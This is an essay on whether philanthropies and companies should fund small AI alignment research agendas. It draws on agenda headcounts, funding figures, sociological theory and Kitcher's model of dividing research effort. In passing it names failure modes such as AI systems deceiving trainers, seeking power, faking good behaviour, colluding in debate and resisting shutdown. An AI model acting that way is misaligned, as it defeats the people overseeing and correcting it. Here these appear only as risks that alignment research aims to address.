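# Whether funders should keep minority AI alignment research agendas alive

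## The alignment field, its funders and the choice they face

AI alignment is research meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than people. This is difficult because developers train a modern language model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They then have to test the model to find out how it behaves. A model that passes every test may still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test, and checking gets harder once the system knows more than its examiners. Alignment is part of the field of AI safety, which also includes measuring what models can do and preventing their misuse.

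Researchers disagree about how to solve the alignment problem, and much of the disagreement comes from how hard they think it is. Some expect the methods that already make chatbots polite and useful to work, with steady improvement, on far more capable systems. Others expect those methods to fail when they matter most, and want a deeper theory first. For instance, a capable system could learn to behave well only while someone is watching. Meanwhile, people and money have gone mostly to a few approaches. Philanthropies, AI companies and governments have to decide whether to keep funding the rest as a hedge, in case the favoured approaches fail, or let them end.

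### Agendas, large and small

A research agenda is a line of work with shared aims, methods and usually people that spans several papers or organisations. A minority agenda is one with a small share of the field's researchers, money and citations, whatever its merit. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, is the fullest catalogue of agendas. It sorts a year of papers and posts, up to November 2025, into about 70 agendas and, for most of them, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTE, where one FTE is one person's full working time). Three large agendas and three small ones show the range of sizes.

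| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | They train a model, see how it behaves, and reward the outputs they want until it behaves better. | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | They take a neural network apart to find out which components carry out which computation. | 100–200 |
| Red-teaming | They attack current models on purpose to see how the models go wrong. | 100 or more |
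| Natural abstractions | They look for a theory of how minds form concepts, so that people could find human concepts inside an AI and direct it towards them. | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | They study which brain circuits produce human social and moral instincts, so that developers could build something similar into an artificial general intelligence (AGI). | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | They build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and machines and defines what it means for one to be aligned with another. | 3 |

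Eighteen of the 70 or so agendas are estimated to have at most ten people working on them. Some depend on one person. Arb Research lists only Steven Byrnes under brain-like AGI safety, for example, and the agenda would probably stop if Byrnes took another job.

The reviewers also guessed how hard a version of the alignment problem each agenda could help with. They put iterative alignment in the average case and all three small agendas in the table in the worst case, in which AI systems seek power and deceive their trainers without ever having practised. They also put reverse engineering, which is not a small agenda, in the worst case. An agenda can therefore look like a poor bet overall but still be the one most worth having if alignment turns out to be very hard, which makes it a candidate for a hedge.

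The size estimates are rough. The reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they covered, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They qualify the figure for iterative alignment with the words "in some sense", and it includes the post-training teams at most AI companies, whose job is also to make products useful. One person can appear under several agendas, so the estimates can't be added up to get a total headcount, and a range of 1–10 allows a tenfold error. The review also listed three titles for AE Studio's agenda that did not exist, as a reader from the company pointed out after publication, although the links led to real work under other names.

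Errors like these affect small agendas most. A review that misses five people in reverse engineering is off by a few percent, but missing Byrnes alone would leave out a whole agenda. Something similar happened a year earlier, when the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) omitted the brain-based work until its researcher mentioned the gap in a comment and the editors added a section.

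The size of each agenda also depends on how finely the reviewers divide the field. They split interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, into more than a dozen agendas, and theory into nine. A coarser division would leave fewer tiny agendas, but even a single combined theory agenda would not be large. The eight theory agendas with an estimate total between 14 and 73 FTE. Even the upper figure, which counts some people more than once, is below the lower estimate for reverse engineering alone.

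A September 2025 count of organisations found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21 percent a year, close to Arb Research's figure of 20 percent. At that rate it would reach about 790 by the end of 2026, though this extrapolation doesn't account for the jump in funding during 2026. A later, informal estimate puts the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred. Researchers who use "alignment" only for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned count far fewer.

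The figures of 500 and 600 are defined differently, so dividing one by the other does not show that iterative alignment takes up more than four-fifths of the field. The September count includes 15 FTE at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, while the figure of 500 includes whole post-training teams. The count also omits many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and it includes one organisation twice. It is safe to conclude from the evidence that there are hundreds of people on one side and a handful on the other, but not to give a percentage.

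### Who pays

AI companies pay for most of the work on iterative alignment and much of the work on interpretability and red-teaming. As a rough indication of scale, Arb Research estimated the share of employees on safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It was below 5 percent at one company and below 3 percent at the other four.

Whether the companies spread this effort widely enough is in dispute. In 2026 researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, launched a nonprofit named Resolution. In their launch announcement, they argue that most safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. The founders were using this argument to recruit. Anthropic alone has about a dozen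 safety teams, on subjects from interpretability to the welfare of models, so the complaint is more convincing about a lack of theory than about a lack of variety in general. One explanation for such narrowing is the sociologist Randall Collins's theory that a community of thinkers can follow only a few positions at once.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder outside the companies. It mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

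The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It budgeted $10–20 million for the main track of its 2026 grant round and smaller sums for two specialised tracks. Most figures for the other philanthropies come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a running digest whose compiler warns that many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
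|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

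These sums cover AI safety broadly, so alignment research receives only part of them, and some money may appear in two rows. Even so, Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the 2026 total, so its opinion of an agenda strongly affects whether that agenda can find money outside the companies.

Government money is harder to trace. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the £30 million Alignment Project. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, helps fund several small agendas.

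### What the funders can choose

When an agenda looks less likely to succeed than the favoured approaches, a funder has to judge whether adding one more researcher or another million dollars to a favoured approach would do more to prevent failure than using them to keep the less likely one going. "Sustain" and "let die" each cover several decisions, and an argument for one decision may not support another.

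The most ambitious way to sustain an agenda is to grow it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and computing needs. The founders want 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, working on several theoretical lines that small groups had pursued separately. One of those groups, Timaeus, started in August 2023 with $143,000, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The money came from four individuals to whom Manifund, an online grants platform, had given funds to distribute. Manifund chose this example to show that its programme works, and a later large grant is evidence of a funder's confidence, not evidence that singular learning theory will make AI systems safe.

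A funder can also hold an agenda at its present size, paying a few people to keep its skills and unwritten knowledge in use so that others could join quickly if its prospects improved. This costs little relative to funding in 2026. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an illustrative figure), the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda cost $900,000 a year. All eighteen agendas of ten people or fewer total 157 FTE at their upper estimates and would cost about $47 million a year, less than 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

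Preserving an agenda's results is cheaper still. The funder pays researchers to write up their findings, including failed attempts, and to leave their proofs, code and data in a form that a stranger could use. Work on the agenda stops, but someone could restart it.

A funder can let an agenda die by cutting a grant before its term ends, which leaves people without salaries they had counted on, or by declining to renew it, which gives them time to look for another funder. A company can also move its staff to other projects. Few agendas end with an announcement, and the 2025 review lists only two as known to be inactive. Some continue with fewer people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, once had about ten people working on the mathematical foundations of agency, but it has since turned mainly to advocacy and keeps a very small research team.

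Keeping a small agenda going takes little money, but the decision is still hard, partly because money is not the scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving names its own staff time as the main limit on what it can do, and its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that it closed an open call for proposals so that staff could seek out projects themselves. An evaluator may need as long to understand a three-person theory agenda as to approve a grant fifty times larger. Experienced researchers are scarce too, and Resolution concedes that by hiring them it may deprive other new organisations of founders. The main sacrifice in supporting a minority agenda is the other work that its researchers and evaluators would have done.

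The debate also often confuses being small, being neglected and being wrong. An agenda is small if few people work on it, and neglected if it receives less support than its prospects justify, so headcount alone can't establish neglect. An agenda with 200 people could be neglected if it deserved 1,000. The learning-theoretic agenda has three people but four listed funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. Arb Research lists no funder for natural abstractions, which is of similar size. A refused application doesn't show that a proposal was weak either, since Coefficient Giving expects to go on "saying no to many proposals, even good ones".

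An agenda is wrong when its central claims are false or its methods cannot achieve what its researchers hope. Its size is only weak evidence of whether it is wrong. Some agendas are small because many people examined them and decided not to pursue them, which does count against them. Others are small because they need rare mathematical training, produce results that outsiders cannot easily judge, or have only just begun. Emergent misalignment, the study of how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave generally, was a new agenda in the 2025 review and already had an estimated 10–50 full-time equivalents. Large agendas also attract objections. The review lists more published critiques of iterative alignment than of natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda combined.

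## How limited attention narrows a field to a few approaches

An agenda can shrink or disappear even if no one has refuted it. According to Randall Collins's theory of limited attention, which he developed from the history of philosophy, some good ideas never find an audience. If the theory also applies to alignment research, paying researchers' salaries may not be enough to keep a minority agenda going.

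### Collins's law of small numbers

*On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (Collins, 2002) summarises a theory based on a comparison of philosophers across Western and Asian history. The theory holds that thinkers get attention by opposing one another. Someone who settles a question gets less attention than someone who gives others something new to argue about, so a lively field has at least two rival positions, and usually three or more, but rarely as many as six. Collins calls this pattern the law of small numbers and the limited room for positions the attention space.

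The limit matters because thinkers produce more good ideas than a field can pay attention to. Young people with well-connected teachers learn early which questions will be argued about next, and those who win attention gain confidence and work harder. Others get discouraged, and some of them leave the field or specialize in a better-known rival's ideas. Students join the schools of thought they have heard of, so a school that loses attention finds no successors and disappears when its members die.

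Limited attention nearly ended Arthur Schopenhauer's philosophy. He had studied under Johann Gottlieb Fichte, one of the leading German Idealists, and had good connections in Goethe's circle. But when he lectured in Berlin in 1820, the Idealists already held the field's attention, and Hegel was becoming the most celebrated of them. Philosophers took Schopenhauer's theory of the will for a variant of Fichte's and ignored it. They had room for his ideas only in the 1850s and 1860s, after they had turned against Hegel. Schopenhauer lived to see the change, and Wagner and Nietzsche became followers.

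Research can therefore have lasting value despite thirty years of neglect. A funder can't infer from this case how often that happens, because historians seldom write about people who stayed obscure.

The law is hard to test. Collins ranked philosophers by the space that later histories give them, and historians might reduce any period to a handful of schools even if people at the time followed more. Collins also treats every specialty as its own attention space, so the 70 or so alignment agendas don't refute the law, since each branch of the field might have room for several. But if one can always add another specialty, the law is difficult to refute with any count. The general claim that attention is scarce is safer than the figure of three to six.

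### What money changes

In Collins's account, money affects ideas only indirectly. It determines how many people can make a living from intellectual work, and those people compete with one another for attention. When a new source of support appears, the school that benefits soon splits into rivals, because it has more places to fill. The Idealists led the reform that created the modern German research university around 1800, then split into followers of Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others. Schools that lose support tend to merge. When the Buddhist monastic universities in India declined, Buddhist thinkers combined their rival traditions into a new synthesis. As the Christian Church gained power in late antiquity, the pagan schools did the same.

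Funding for AI safety is growing fast, so the first pattern suggests that much of the new money will produce rival versions of approaches that are already large. There would then be more agendas without much more variety in their basic assumptions. The second pattern suggests that agendas losing support may combine rather than vanish. Resolution's plan to combine several small theoretical agendas in one organisation looks like such a merger, except that it comes with a very large grant. If Collins is right, its researchers will start to split into camps once they feel secure.

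Collins's theory also implies that a grant can pay salaries without attracting attention to the work. Schopenhauer, for example, had inherited money and a platform at a leading university but no audience. The four main schools of Hellenistic Greece (the Platonists, Aristotelians, Stoics and Epicureans) are evidence against this. They kept their places for several centuries, which Collins connects with their organisations' property and steady income. Unlike Schopenhauer, they could also train their own successors. So a grant that covers only salaries may leave an agenda's researchers without students, while one that also pays for teaching posts, courses and conferences may help them build an audience. Even a small grant can give researchers time to attract attention, as it did for Timaeus.

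Secure funding has a drawback, though. Collins observes that well-supported schools can survive any amount of criticism without giving up their basic ideas. In late medieval Europe, rival schools of scholastic philosophy controlled their own universities and kept opponents out of teaching posts. A permanent endowment could protect a mistaken agenda as easily as a neglected one. In the most innovative periods Collins describes, rivals met in the same few places. Muslim and Jewish philosophers in Islamic Spain, for instance, served at the same courts and argued with each other. This is a reason to place minority-agenda researchers alongside their critics rather than give them their own institution.

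### Whether alignment resembles philosophy or natural science

Collins explicitly leaves open how far the natural sciences follow the same pattern. In what he calls rapid-discovery science, researchers settle a controversy quickly and build the next discoveries on the result. They also argue over who found something first, which they can do only if they agree on what counts as a finding. An ignored scientist in such a field can win attention by getting a result that others can reproduce, an option Schopenhauer lacked.

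Some alignment research works like this. Emergent misalignment attracted researchers quickly, probably because other teams could easily repeat and vary the original experiment.

Alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as solving the problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment". A system may count as aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, if it doesn't worsen social problems, or if it doesn't pursue goals that would lead it to take over. Making a model more competent can be progress in the first sense and a danger in the third. Even people who worry about takeover disagree about why it's hard to prevent. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are two of the field's best-known theorists, and Christiano has published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list of core difficulties.

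Checks on results are also rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which had been independently verified. Because the sample is so small, the true share of verified papers could be as high as 27.8 percent, but even that would be low for a science that builds quickly on settled results.

Collins's theory probably fits the theoretical agendas best, because outsiders can't easily test their results. It fits experiments on current models less well. Several of the theoretical agendas are also among the smallest.

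### Why researchers choose tractable problems

A field could also narrow even with unlimited attention, because some problems yield results sooner than others. John Wentworth made this argument in a widely read postmortem of the alignment field in December 2024, though he has a stake in it because he works on the natural abstractions agenda.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when it or someone else has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, sees no way forward and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. After enough cases like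 these, most of the field works on problems like Bob's, although nobody has compared how much the two problems matter.

A difference in persistence can produce a large imbalance over several grants. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 newcomers divide equally between tractable and hard problems, and that after each grant 80 percent of those working on tractable problems continue, but only 40 percent of those working on hard ones do. After three grants, about 26 people remain on the tractable problems and 3 on the hard ones.

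Wentworth adds two causes. Some researchers never get as far as Alice. They glimpse the central difficulty, see nowhere to start, turn back to something easier and then find reasons why it is useful. AI companies also have an incentive to adopt whichever theory of risk is most compatible with building powerful systems quickly, and they can hire accordingly.

Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers work on easy problems rather than on the ones that must be solved for humanity to survive. He links to earlier arguments for this assumption but doesn't defend it in the postmortem. The selection model doesn't depend on it, and Wentworth grants that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones. The model helps explain why an agenda's size is weak evidence of its merit, but it gives no reason to think small agendas are better.

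Other researchers described similar pressures in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. One wrote that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than they should, and that short grants, which require visible progress, had delayed the commenter's own decision to stop. A commenter from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, wanted to give some newcomers one or two years to explore without the pressure of six-month grants. Theoretical work offers little feedback along the way, so researchers can go wrong for a long time without noticing, and funders have little evidence of progress to judge.

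Newcomers may also never come across the smaller agendas. One commenter reported that BlueDot, which runs a standard introductory course, had dropped its module on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and decisions are and how a system could have them reliably. The commenter thought the course mainly steered people towards experimental work and the alignment teams at AI companies. A physics doctoral student in the same discussion was willing to work as a badly paid assistant to someone with theoretical ambitions, but their only lead was to apply to MATS. Mentors are bound to be scarce in small agendas, since an agenda with three researchers can supervise only a few students.

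When few organisations work on a subject, one of them can also discredit it by giving up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute pioneered agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, commented that when the institute more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was hopeless.

These accounts come from people with their own positions to defend, and part of Wentworth's conflicts with figures from MATS. He blamed recruitment through student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and argued that the field needs people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. The commenter from MATS replied that only about 20 percent of its recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. Student groups came last among the six main sources of applicants.

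Published research shows some convergence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely on people's preferences instead. The researchers collected these papers by following citations from four influential papers on training models with human preferences, so their sample was likely to favor that approach. Their finding is better evidence that work within the largest agenda is uniform than that other agendas are lacking.

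### The replies to Wentworth

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as a rare place where people made progress on the central problems. He first replied with a parody, posted under *The Field of AI Alignment*, about a physicist named John who would rather provocatively dismiss other researchers' work than find out what they do. In a longer reply, he agreed that mathematical work on alignment is neglected and could prove crucial. But he thought it might come too late or fail while more ordinary methods succeed, and that even successful theory would have to engage with those methods. He also worried that sweeping attacks antagonise the people theorists need to persuade. If Collins is right that opposition wins notice, Wentworth's tone may have helped the postmortem find readers, though not necessarily supporters.

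One researcher replied to Gietelink Oldenziel that experimental work is valuable but far less neglected than theory, so an additional person would now do more good by working on theory. This argument is about what one more researcher would add to each approach rather than which approach is better, and a funder has to make the same comparison.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, objected that work that avoids the apparent core of a problem can still lead to it. Many specialists in language and vision once dismissed neural networks as superficial pattern matching that didn't address real understanding, but the networks turned out to be major progress. Wentworth replied that the trouble with alignment is which work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad. Gao pointed out that AI researchers had also paid little attention at first to some of the papers that later mattered most, including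 early results on how models improve with size. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. The example of neural networks supports both sides, since a neglected approach succeeded, but it did so through experiments where critics had demanded deeper theory.

Another commenter thought the field's worst mistake was spending too long on theory before experimenting with real models, which is almost the opposite of Wentworth's view. Another critic thought researchers had lost as much by persisting with failing agendas as by choosing easy problems, and noted that many of the leading agendas of 2018 have made little progress since.

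Wentworth proposed recruiting physicists and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. In Collins's terms, they would have their own attention space, with places that the large agendas could not fill. But they would also hear less criticism. Kosoy, who liked the postmortem, thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suffered from being an echo chamber and from paying too little attention to earlier research.

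### The separation of AI safety from AI ethics

A larger separation already exists between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and unfair decisions that AI systems cause today. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and recorded who had written papers together. They chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, though Jha and colleagues describe the work as a study of citations.

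Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined people in the same field, compared with roughly half under random pairing. Of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9 percent were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

The 83.1 percent figure probably overstates the gap between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of these authors as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both fields. The percentages for safety, ethics and both together are consistent only if the calculation excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to one field. The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker still. The best-connected 1 percent of authors accounted for 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields,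 but they accounted for 52.9 percent when the field labels were random. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

The study also treats AI safety as one group. Someone who trains chatbots and someone who works on the mathematics of agents would both count as safety authors, so the results can't show whether alignment agendas are isolated from one another. Small theoretical agendas may barely appear in the study because it leaves out preprints and online posts. It also doesn't show whether people who never write together read each other's work.

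Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, including preprints, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model placed 95.4 percent in the category of disengagement. A narrow technical paper has little reason to mention the other field, so a high figure is partly to be expected. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side. In Collins's account, rivals gain notice by arguing with each other, so safety and ethics look more like two separate attention spaces than like competitors within one.

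Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see an advantage in such separation, because each community can pursue its own questions without having to compromise. The disadvantage is that researchers in both fields work on some of the same problems, such as how to make sense of a machine's reasoning, without learning from each other.

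## When to divide effort although one approach looks best

The pressures that narrow a field would matter little if its favourite approach were certain to work. Since it isn't, a field may be able to raise its chance of success by moving some people from the approach that looks best to one that looks worse. The argument for such a hedge has four premises:

1. Nobody knows which agenda will work.
2. The agendas' failures are not strongly correlated, so one may succeed where another fails.
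3. Each researcher who joins an approach adds less than the one before.
4. If a minority agenda succeeded, AI developers would adopt its results.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher turned the argument into a mathematical model. He didn't have AI in mind, but we can use the model to work out how much each premise matters.

### Kitcher's model

Kitcher begins with the 18th-century chemists who were abandoning the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston in favour of Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 one morning in 1787, and an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch when they heard the result. Each chemist's choice would be reasonable, but the whole community would be working on a single theory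 because of a two-point difference in the evidence.

The model itself is about methods. Some chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, which is the more promising method, or build models by guesswork. A return function gives the chance that a method succeeds when n people work on it. Kitcher's simplest one is:

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly adding people brings the chance of success towards p. If k is 0.05, the first 14 people raise the chance to half of p and the first 46 raise it to nine-tenths of p, so everyone who joins later can together add only the remaining tenth.

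Let p1 be the limit for the stronger approach, p2 the limit for the weaker one, and N the total number of researchers. With n people on the stronger approach, the chance that one of the two succeeds is p1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p2(1 − e^(−k(N−n))), provided that both can't succeed. The best split is the point where moving one more person would cost the stronger approach as much as it gained the weaker one, so that p1e^(−kn) = p2e^(−k(N−n)). Taking logarithms gives:

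n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

If the result is N or more, everyone should work on the stronger approach. Dividing the field is therefore worthwhile when ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN.

Suppose k is 0.05, the stronger approach has a limit of 50 percent and the weaker one has a limit of 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for alignment. The difference between the logarithms of the limits is 1.61. With 20 researchers, kN is 1, which is less than 1.61, so nobody should work on the weaker approach. With 100 researchers, kN is 5, and about 34 of them should work on the weaker approach.

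| Researchers | Limit of the weaker approach | Best split (stronger / weaker) | Chance of success with everyone on the stronger | Chance of success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 20 / 0 | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 66 / 34 | 49.7% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 10% | 116 / 84 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 89 / 11 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

With 100 researchers, moving 34 people from the stronger approach to the weaker one lowers the stronger approach's chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points, because it already had nearly all the people it could use. The weaker approach's chance rises by 8.2 points. Moving only ten people would raise the overall chance to 53.4 percent and achieve more than half of the possible improvement. If returns diminish from the first person onwards, keeping a small agenda at its present size can be worth a lot even if nobody is willing to expand it.

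As the last row of the table shows, an approach isn't worth hedging on merely because it could work. The formula still assigns 11 people to an approach with a limit of 1 percent, but they raise the overall chance by less than 0.2 percentage points. A funder with other uses for those people would probably do better to ignore the formula.

People who think alignment is very hard often want to support many agendas. Whether the model supports this depends on what they mean by "hard". If they mean that the favoured approach probably can't work at all, p1 is low and close to p2, and more people belong on the alternatives. But if they mean that any approach would take an enormous amount of work, k is low, and dividing a small field leaves both approaches far from finished. If k were 0.01 in the example, all 100 researchers should work on the stronger approach.

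Kitcher warns that it may be unrealistic to assume diminishing returns from the first person onwards. He also analyses approaches that achieve little until enough people have joined. The work of a handful of researchers on such an approach may be wasted.

The meaning of a 50 percent limit is also unclear. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that an approach either has sound assumptions or doesn't, so any figure between zero and one must be a bet that people are willing to make. Two funders can therefore apply the same formula to the same field and get different splits. The model is most useful for checking which disagreements would change a decision.

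### When approaches fail together

Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can succeed to keep the algebra short, and reports that similar conclusions follow without this assumption. It fits alignment poorly, because a theory of agents and a method for reading a model's internal workings could both succeed. It also makes dividing effort look better than it is, because it means that the weaker approach succeeds only when the stronger one fails. The gain from the same 66/34 split is quite different under other assumptions.

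| How the two approaches' successes are related | Chance of at least one success | Change from putting everyone on the stronger (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|
| They never both succeed | 56.3% | +6.7 points |
| They succeed or fail independently | 52.4% | +2.7 points |
| The weaker succeeds only if the stronger does too | 48.2% | −1.5 points |

If the approaches are independent, the best split moves slightly, to 72 and 28, and dividing the field is still worthwhile. If the weaker approach works only when the stronger one does, dividing the field loses 1.5 points and gains nothing. So a funder needs to know how likely an agenda is to succeed if the favoured approach fails, which can be very different from how likely it is to succeed overall.

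*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far existing alignment techniques share their weaknesses. Safety engineers often combine several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. The paper gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10 percent, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

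Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three that developers can most easily add to current training had similar weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people rate highly, and a variant has another AI do the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor. Dung and Mai judge AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback to five of those six. All three could fail, for example, if models learn early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. A company with a separate team on each technique would therefore be much less hedged than the number of teams suggests.

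Other combinations look better. Debate between AI systems might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, but it could fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, doesn't depend on a debate but might miss a model that had learned to deceive early in training. In Dung and Mai's table, the two share only one of the seven weaknesses: a model may behave well on cases like those in its training and dangerously elsewhere. Every one of the seven techniques has this weakness except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

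Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails whenever the others do. This conclusion is good support for some minority agendas, but the evidence behind it is thin. Dung and Mai rated the techniques by argument rather than experiment, and they call their ratings highly uncertain. In their table, they mark iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They didn't assess natural abstractions, brain-like AGI safety or the learning-theoretic agenda. Those agendas start from different ideas than the large agendas, but nobody has shown that they would succeed where the large ones fail.

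### Whether developers would adopt a success

In Kitcher's model, everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, as when chemists check a proposed structure against further measurements. Alignment has no such agreed test, so researchers on a small agenda could solve their problem without convincing the people who build AI systems.

Developers might also recognise a solution but reject it because of what they would have to give up in performance, money or time, often called a safety tax. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and doubt that competing companies would accept that. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to help break up every task. These two techniques have the fewest of the other weaknesses in the table, partly because they depart from the usual way of training models, but that departure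 also raises their safety tax. The agendas that would make the best hedges may therefore be the ones developers are least likely to use.

Dividing the field can gain much less if developers might not adopt a success of the weaker approach. Suppose there is only an even chance that they would, while they would certainly adopt a success of the stronger one. The weaker approach's effective limit then falls from 10 to 5 percent. With 100 researchers, the best division puts 27 people on it rather than 34, and the gain from dividing the field drops from 6.7 points to 2.7.

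A hedge's value depends on whether developers would adopt it after the favoured approach had visibly failed, not on whether they would adopt it today. They would probably be more likely to adopt it then, as long as the failure became visible before it did irreversible damage. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. Some researchers, for example, are designing agents that wouldn't resist being shut down. Developers have little reason to switch to such a design now, but they might if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem in ordinary systems. Dung and Mai also think publicly funded projects could afford expensive techniques more easily than companies can.

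### How a hedge differs from a financial portfolio

Advocates of diversity in alignment research often call it a portfolio approach. Like investors, funders have reason to avoid choices that would all fail together. But an investor diversifies mainly to make returns less variable, and receives the average of what the assets earn. A funder of alignment research needs at least one approach to succeed, and ten failures alongside it would matter little.

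Suppose a funder supports ten agendas, each with a 10 percent chance of success. On average, one will succeed, whether or not their outcomes are related. But the chance of at least one success is 65 percent if the agendas are independent and 10 percent if they all succeed or all fail together. A funder who looked only at the average would miss this important difference.

Reducing variability isn't a good substitute for this aim either. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it doesn't. Raising the chance of solving alignment from 20 to 40 percent would be an improvement, even though it would increase the variance from 0.16 to 0.24.

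A funder can't assume that spreading support more thinly always makes a better hedge, because the success of a research agenda depends on how many people work on it. A small investor, by contrast, can buy one share in each of a hundred companies without affecting how well any of them does.

### Choosing agendas by their assumptions

Since nobody can measure how correlated the agendas' failures are, a funder might look at what each agenda assumes. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna proposed this early on, in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She argues that a line of research is worth having if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI.

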